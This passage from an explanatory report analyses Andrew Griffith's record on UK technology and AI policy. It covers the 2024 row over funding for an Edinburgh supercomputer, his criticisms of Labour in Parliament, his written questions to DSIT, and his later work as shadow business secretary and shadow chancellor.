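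He also asked for a list of expected underspends in DSIT and each of its public bodies. The reply, which Beyond the Vote reproduces, gave figures for the whole government instead. It cited a forecast overspend of £21.9 billion on departments' resource budgets, or £16.4 billion after £5.5 billion of savings. The forecast already allowed for £7.1 billion that the Treasury expected to go unspent. Resource budgets pay for day-to-day costs such as salaries, so these figures did not cover capital spending, the category that includes a supercomputer.

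DSIT neither confirmed nor denied Griffith's claim, though it could have been more forthcoming. When the Conservative MP Julia Lopez asked the culture department the same question about 24 May, its minister told her that the department was not forecasting an underspend, according to UK Parliament's *Department for Culture, Media and Sport* (2024). Griffith had been one of the ministers receiving the advice, so he was in a position to know, but he never gave an amount.

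The year's accounts would not settle the point either, because they record DSIT's spending up to March 2025, under a different government with different plans. In any case, an underspend would have been weak evidence that the computer was funded. An underspend is money left over in one year, which a department cannot simply keep for later, whereas the computer's cost ran over many years and UKRI did not plan to install the first part until 2025. An underspend can also arise because projects are running late.

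### The Edinburgh project returns

In July 2024 Griffith had also asked whether Kyle would publish an AI strategy, and DSIT mentioned an AI Opportunities Action Plan in its reply. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who had helped to organise the Bletchley summit, drew up the plan. In January 2025 ministers accepted his main recommendation on computing, to expand the country's "sovereign" capacity at least twentyfold by 2030, according to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*. They also promised a new facility that would double the capacity of the AI Research Resource. To help scientists outside AI, they extended the life of ARCHER2, the national supercomputer at Edinburgh, to November 2026, according to SCL's *UK Government issues response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025).

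Villegas (2025) reported another clash between Kyle and the Conservatives over the 2024 argument in *Funding for Edinburgh's supercomputer 'never existed', says technology secretary*, dated 14 May. Griffith had moved to the business brief by then.

Four weeks later, in the spending review of 11 June 2025, Labour revived the project. Rachel Reeves, the chancellor, confirmed "up to £750 million" for a new national supercomputer at Edinburgh. The amount was not final because DSIT and UKRI still had to settle on a size that gave value for money. The UK government's *Scotland to host UK's national supercomputer as Chancellor confirms £750 million investment* promised the UK's most powerful supercomputer but did not call it exascale.

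Labour shelved £500 million for the AI Research Resource in 2024, but in July 2025 ministers promised over £1 billion to expand it 20 times by 2030, according to the UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap*. BABL AI's *UK Unveils £2 Billion Compute Roadmap to Secure AI Leadership* reported that the target was to go from 21 to 420 "AI exaFLOPS". AI exaFLOPS count the quick, low-precision calculations that AI systems can use, while the exascale label normally refers to the more exact arithmetic of scientific simulation, so the target is not equivalent to 420 exascale computers.

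The revival supports Griffith's case for the project. Ten months after shelving it, Labour decided to spend nearly as much on a national supercomputer at Edinburgh as the Conservatives had promised, and to fund it through UKRI, the route he had described. Griffith had told Kyle to go back to the Treasury, which eventually provided the money.

Reeves's later funding of the computer does not show that the money was there in 2024. She provided it in a spending review, the step that Griffith had admitted was incomplete when his party left office. Labour also funded the project before it was fully costed. Kyle had promised the peers that his plans would be "fully costed, fully funded", but in June 2025 the computer had a spending limit and no settled size.

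Progress since then has been slow. EPCC launched the competition for a supplier at the end of July 2026 and expects to announce the winner early in 2027. The building is further ahead. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, signed the last beam of its steel frame in September, according to EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026). The computer room will supply 24 megawatts to the machine itself, about 14 times Edinburgh Airport's average use.

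EPCC expects the service to start in the first quarter of 2028, whereas the Conservatives had planned to begin installation in 2025. The pause probably accounts for much of that delay, though the Conservative timetable might have slipped too, since it depended on a business case and a spending review. Mark Parsons, EPCC's director, called it "disappointing" that the UK had not moved faster, but said the wait had given researchers time to adapt their software to the new type of machine. He was more critical of UKRI for "inexplicably" deciding to close ARCHER2 more than a year before its replacement arrives.

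## Griffith's wider criticism of Labour's technology policy

Griffith made his argument about the supercomputer near the end of his speech on 2 September 2024, in a debate on technology in public services. He and Kyle agreed on much of that subject. Griffith said Kyle's speech had "much in it to commend" and that the Conservatives would support Labour where it delivered. He then criticised Labour over its union links, its research budget and a senior appointment in Kyle's department.

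### Productivity and the unions

Griffith mainly argued that the state gets too little for its money. He said that the public sector produces about a fifth of national output but is far less productive than the private sector, and that technology could help close the gap. He suggested driverless trains, farm robots, better electronic tagging of offenders, sensors at the border and quicker handling of criminal cases. As an example of a Conservative achievement, he said that a new passport now took less than three weeks thanks to cloud-based systems, and that in March 99% of applications had met their target time.

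He gave no figure for the productivity gap, which is hard to measure because most public services have no market price. He also gave no earlier figure for passports, so MPs could not tell how much the new systems had improved the service.

According to House of Commons records, Kyle had already made a similar case that evening. He said using AI in health, education and policing could raise productivity by almost £24 billion a year, and that adults in the UK spent 3 billion hours a year on government paperwork. Chi Onwurah, who spoke straight after Griffith, objected to the Conservatives' record rather than to his aim. She praised the Government Digital Service, set up in 2011 to put services online, but said Conservative ministers had failed to spread its methods across Whitehall and local government.

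The next day, the Open Data Institute (ODI), which promotes better use of data, wrote that efficiency should mean better services as well as savings, and that the data systems needed for both were "not cost-neutral". Griffith had promised support for "better outcomes at a lower cost" but had not discussed what the government would have to spend first.

Griffith was blunter than Kyle about jobs. He said that the business case for many new technologies "has an impact on workers" and that Kyle must ignore the objections of "his party's union paymasters". He later offered to help Kyle "face down the union luddites in his party". He did not name a union that had blocked a particular technology, and his remark about driverless trains was a complaint about strikes.

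Kyle had addressed the issue before Griffith spoke, when the Conservative MP Richard Holden asked whether public-sector pay deals would require staff to accept new technology. Kyle replied that Holden was setting productivity against the interests of workers. He described a Huddersfield hospital where AI gave the all-clear on 20% of scans. He said the hospital had retrained its radiologists, put them on a higher pay scale, and now handled 1,000 scans a week instead of 700. When the Labour MP Gareth Snell asked about training for workers whose skills go out of date, Kyle said he was working on that with the education secretary.

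The Huddersfield example only partly addresses Griffith's point. A hospital with patients waiting can use faster technology to treat more of them without cutting jobs, but a railway with driverless trains needs fewer drivers, even if passengers benefit. Griffith was right that some technologies will eliminate jobs, and Kyle did not say what the government would do in those cases.

Other MPs worried about technology that fails. Jim Shannon of the Democratic Unionist Party mentioned the Horizon scandal, in which faulty Post Office software produced false results. Debbie Abrahams of Labour warned of racial bias in medical devices and of algorithms that treat people unfairly. Her colleague Dawn Butler asked for "guard rails" so companies would know their responsibilities, and Kyle promised to build in safety from the start.

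Griffith did not address any of these points. He also said nothing about the AI law that Kyle had just promised again, though he had attacked that plan on ConservativeHome 12 days earlier.

### Research spending

Griffith said that the last government had raised public research spending by 29%, to £20 billion a year, and that the Conservative manifesto had promised a further 10% over the life of the Parliament. He asked Kyle to match it, because researchers were "desperate" for certainty about funding.

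The law firm Mishcon de Reya gave the manifesto figure for research spending as £22 billion a year. A rise from £20 billion to £22 billion over a five-year Parliament is just under 2% a year, so if inflation ran at the Bank of England's 2% target, it would only keep research spending level in real terms. The pledge would have given universities a figure to plan around, but it would have left little money for large new projects unless UKRI cut something else.

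The planned spending also included more than £1.5 billion for large computing clusters and research into the safe and responsible use of AI. Griffith quoted the 10% but left out the safety research, the part of the pledge most relevant to the risks other MPs had raised.

Kyle interrupted Griffith twice about the supercomputer but did not respond to the 10% challenge either time. He later reported a real-terms rise in DSIT's own research budget. That budget covers only part of public research, but the rise was larger than the Conservative pledge would probably have produced.

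Another Labour MP, Polly Billington, said that Griffith was on record as opposing solar and wind farms, and asked if he was "a shadow anti-science Secretary". Griffith did not mention wind in his reply, but said that solar panels belonged on warehouses, car parks, supermarkets and new homes, and that he objected to them on productive farmland. He could have pointed to his time as the government's net zero business champion, a role he took on in November 2020, according to Politics.co.uk's profile *Andrew Griffith*.

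### The director general appointment

Griffith's sharpest attack was on Kyle's choice of Emily Middleton as a director general at DSIT to design the department's new "digital centre" for government. Griffith described her as a Labour supporter who had donated £66,000.

Griffith argued that the post was too senior to fill in this way. A director general ranks just below the permanent secretary, the department's top official, and can hire, dismiss and promote civil servants. Griffith believed that DSIT had only three directors general. He argued that if a minister can give such a post to a political ally, officials may think that their careers depend on pleasing a party, and a later government could not easily restore their independence. He also said that Kyle had announced the new department and filled the post in the same week, so existing civil servants had no chance to be considered.

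Griffith asked whether Kyle had told the permanent secretary and the Civil Service Commission, which oversees recruitment, about the donation. He also asked why Kyle had not stood aside from the decision, since the ministerial code tells ministers to avoid even the appearance of a conflict of interest. He said the prime minister's adviser on ministerial standards, Sir Laurie Magnus, should investigate if Kyle would not answer and publish the correspondence.

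Holden supported him, saying he knew of no earlier appointment at that level made that way. Max Wilkinson, a Liberal Democrat, said he was interested in the question of cronyism but had come for a debate about technology, and asked whether Griffith had any opinions on that. Snell asked what it had done for civil service morale when a Conservative prime minister called officials "the blob" and cabinet ministers left notes on their desks asking where they were. Griffith accepted that the discussion had strayed from its subject, and he moved on. Kyle intervened twice, but neither time answered the questions about the donation.

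DSIT had given a partial answer in writing. Griffith tabled five questions about the appointment, dated 26 July, and received the same reply to all of them, according to Beyond the Vote. DSIT wrote that the post was for a fixed term and had gone through the appropriate approvals, "including Civil Service Commission under exception 1", which allows temporary appointments without open competition. It added that it would advertise permanent roles in the usual way.

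The reply addressed two of his questions. It showed that the commission had been involved and implied that there had been no open competition. It did not say whether a Cabinet Office committee on senior posts had approved the choice, or how officials had graded the job. It also did not settle the point about the donation, which he had raised in September but not in these five questions. The commission's approval would be less reassuring if nobody had told it about the donation.

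Griffith's claim that the appointment was already damaging morale was weaker, because he offered no evidence. The fixed term also limited the harm, and DSIT had promised competition for permanent posts. But a minister who uses a temporary exception to fill one of a department's most senior jobs makes it easier for the next minister to do the same, and Kyle did not address that risk.

### What Griffith asked about AI, data and regulation

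Griffith's other written questions to DSIT that July were mostly about money and timing. Three concerned plans that Labour had announced or that he thought it should have:

| Date of question | What Griffith asked | What DSIT answered |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July 2024 | The budget and timetable for the National Data Library | DSIT was planning both; it gave no figure or date |
| 22 July 2024 | When the Regulatory Innovation Office would start, and its budget | Officials were choosing its first areas of work; details would follow |
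| 25 July 2024 | Whether Kyle would publish an AI strategy | AI would support growth and public services, through the AI Opportunities Action Plan among other things |

The National Data Library was Labour's plan to make public-sector data easier for researchers, businesses and public services to find and use. DSIT promised "strong safeguards" without describing them. Griffith did not ask what they would be, or whether companies could train AI models on the data.

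Labour intended the Regulatory Innovation Office to support growth by improving how regulators deal with new technology. Of all Labour's plans, this one came closest to Griffith's own argument in 2023 that investors in AI needed regulatory certainty. He asked for a date and a budget, but not whether the office would make regulators settle their rules sooner or whether AI would be among its first subjects.

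He also asked when the Government Digital Service and the Incubator for AI, a team that builds AI tools for government, would move from the Cabinet Office to DSIT, and how much the move would cost. DSIT had not confirmed a timetable and did not give a cost. In the September debate he said that "time will tell" whether the move was a good idea, and the ODI cited the remark approvingly.

Beyond the Vote lists 20 of his questions to DSIT dated 22 to 26 July. Eight were about budgets, savings or timetables, and five were about the director general. Three were the questions about AI legislation and foreign AI rules, and one was about the AI strategy. The other three were about life sciences, the space workforce and a mathematics academy. None mentioned the AI Safety Institute, access to unreleased models, or the misuse of AI for cyber-attacks or weapons.

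Asking about cost suited a former finance director now in opposition, and Griffith was right to ask for budgets when Labour was accusing his own party of making unfunded promises. But he was almost certain to get empty answers, because the government was less than three weeks old when he asked the first of these questions. The safety institute already existed, and he had left its parent department that same month. He could have asked how many models it was testing or which companies were cooperating, and ministers would have found it harder to reply that they were still making plans.

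### Shadow business secretary, November 2024 to August 2026

After Griffith moved to the business brief, AI almost disappeared from his public work. No statement by him on AI safety, data centres or AI and copyright has been found from his nearly 22 months in that post. He often spoke about jobs, employment law, taxes and energy costs, but as subjects separate from AI.

The clearest example is his speech to the Conservative conference on 6 October 2025, which did not mention AI. Griffith (2025) said in *Backing the makers* that British companies paid four times as much for energy as their competitors. He promised to abolish business rates for shops, pubs and leisure businesses, to reverse parts of Labour's employment bill and to make it easier for small companies to open bank accounts. He admitted that the Conservatives had made mistakes in office, including "more regulations", but did not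 say which ones.

Mel Stride, then shadow chancellor, spoke at the same conference that day and began with AI. *Responsible Radicalism* (Stride, 2025) describes his visit to AI companies in Silicon Valley, where he found lower taxes, cheaper energy and investors spending billions. Griffith also wanted lower taxes and cheaper energy, but he argued for them using the examples of pubs, shops and the self-employed.

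On 15 December 2025 Griffith told the Commons that Britain had its "worst ever graduate jobs market". According to Parallel Parliament's *34 Andrew Griffith debates involving the Department for Business and Trade*, he cited an estimate by the job-search company Adzuna that graduate vacancies had fallen by 33%, and said that unemployment among 16- to 24-year-olds had reached 15%. He was opposing the Employment Rights Bill, particularly Labour's plan to remove the £118,000 limit on compensation for unfair dismissal. Angela Rayner, the former deputy prime minister, asked him what was wrong with protecting people from unfair dismissal, and he asked in reply what was wrong with protecting them from unemployment. He blamed Labour for the lost jobs and did not discuss whether employers were hiring fewer graduates because of AI.

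Griffith's written questions followed the same pattern. Parallel Parliament lists six that the science department answered between January 2025 and January 2026, on paternity leave, satellites, mobile networks and the effect of data protection rules on small businesses. The data protection question came closest to AI policy. Chris Bryant, a Labour minister, replied in July 2025 that a new data law would simplify the rules, and that officials would keep talking to businesses as it took effect.

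On 16 March 2026 Companies House, the public register of businesses, announced that a flaw in its online filing system had allowed unauthorised access to company details. Griffith tabled questions the same day, asking when the fault had begun and how many companies' details it had exposed, including directors' home addresses. Beyond the Vote reports that he was told an update had introduced the fault on 11 October 2025, five months earlier. The government could not yet say how many companies it had affected.

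### Shadow chancellor since August 2026

No statement on AI by Griffith as shadow chancellor has come to light either. In his first weeks in the job, he focused mainly on tax and the size of the state. In *Burnham's only belief is that the state knows best*, a City AM article of 30 September, Griffith (2026) complained that the prime minister had devoted his first conference speech to state control and ignored the taxes that businesses pay.

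Griffith then promised the "most ambitious deregulation project in a generation". Alencar (2026), in *Griffith pledges 'most ambitious deregulation project' in generation*, reported that Griffith would abolish the Environment Agency and Natural England, drop environmental standards for new housing, and leave an international treaty on environmental decisions so that Britain could build nuclear power stations more quickly. Faster planning and more electricity would help companies that build data centres, but Griffith is not on record as making that argument. The pledge is weak evidence of how he would treat AI companies, because he targeted existing rules in other industries and Britain still had no frontier AI law to repeal.

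In his conference speech on 5 October, Griffith promised to cut at least one tax at every Budget and urged young people not to emigrate, according to *Top Tory pleads with young people to stay in Britain* (Alencar, 2026). Two weeks later, he wrote in *A Conservative government would make taxes lower, simpler and fairer* (Griffith, 2026) that Britain ranked 30th of 38 developed countries in an index of tax competitiveness.

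AI became a much larger political subject that autumn. On 4 December, four days after Burnham read MPs the AI Security Institute's warning, PoliticsHome's *Where Are The Political Dividing Lines Being Drawn On AI?* (2026) discussed the differences between the parties. Griffith had said nothing recent to compare with the Conservative position. His last clear statement on AI rules was the ConservativeHome article of August 2024, written when he held a different brief and before Labour had shelved its law.
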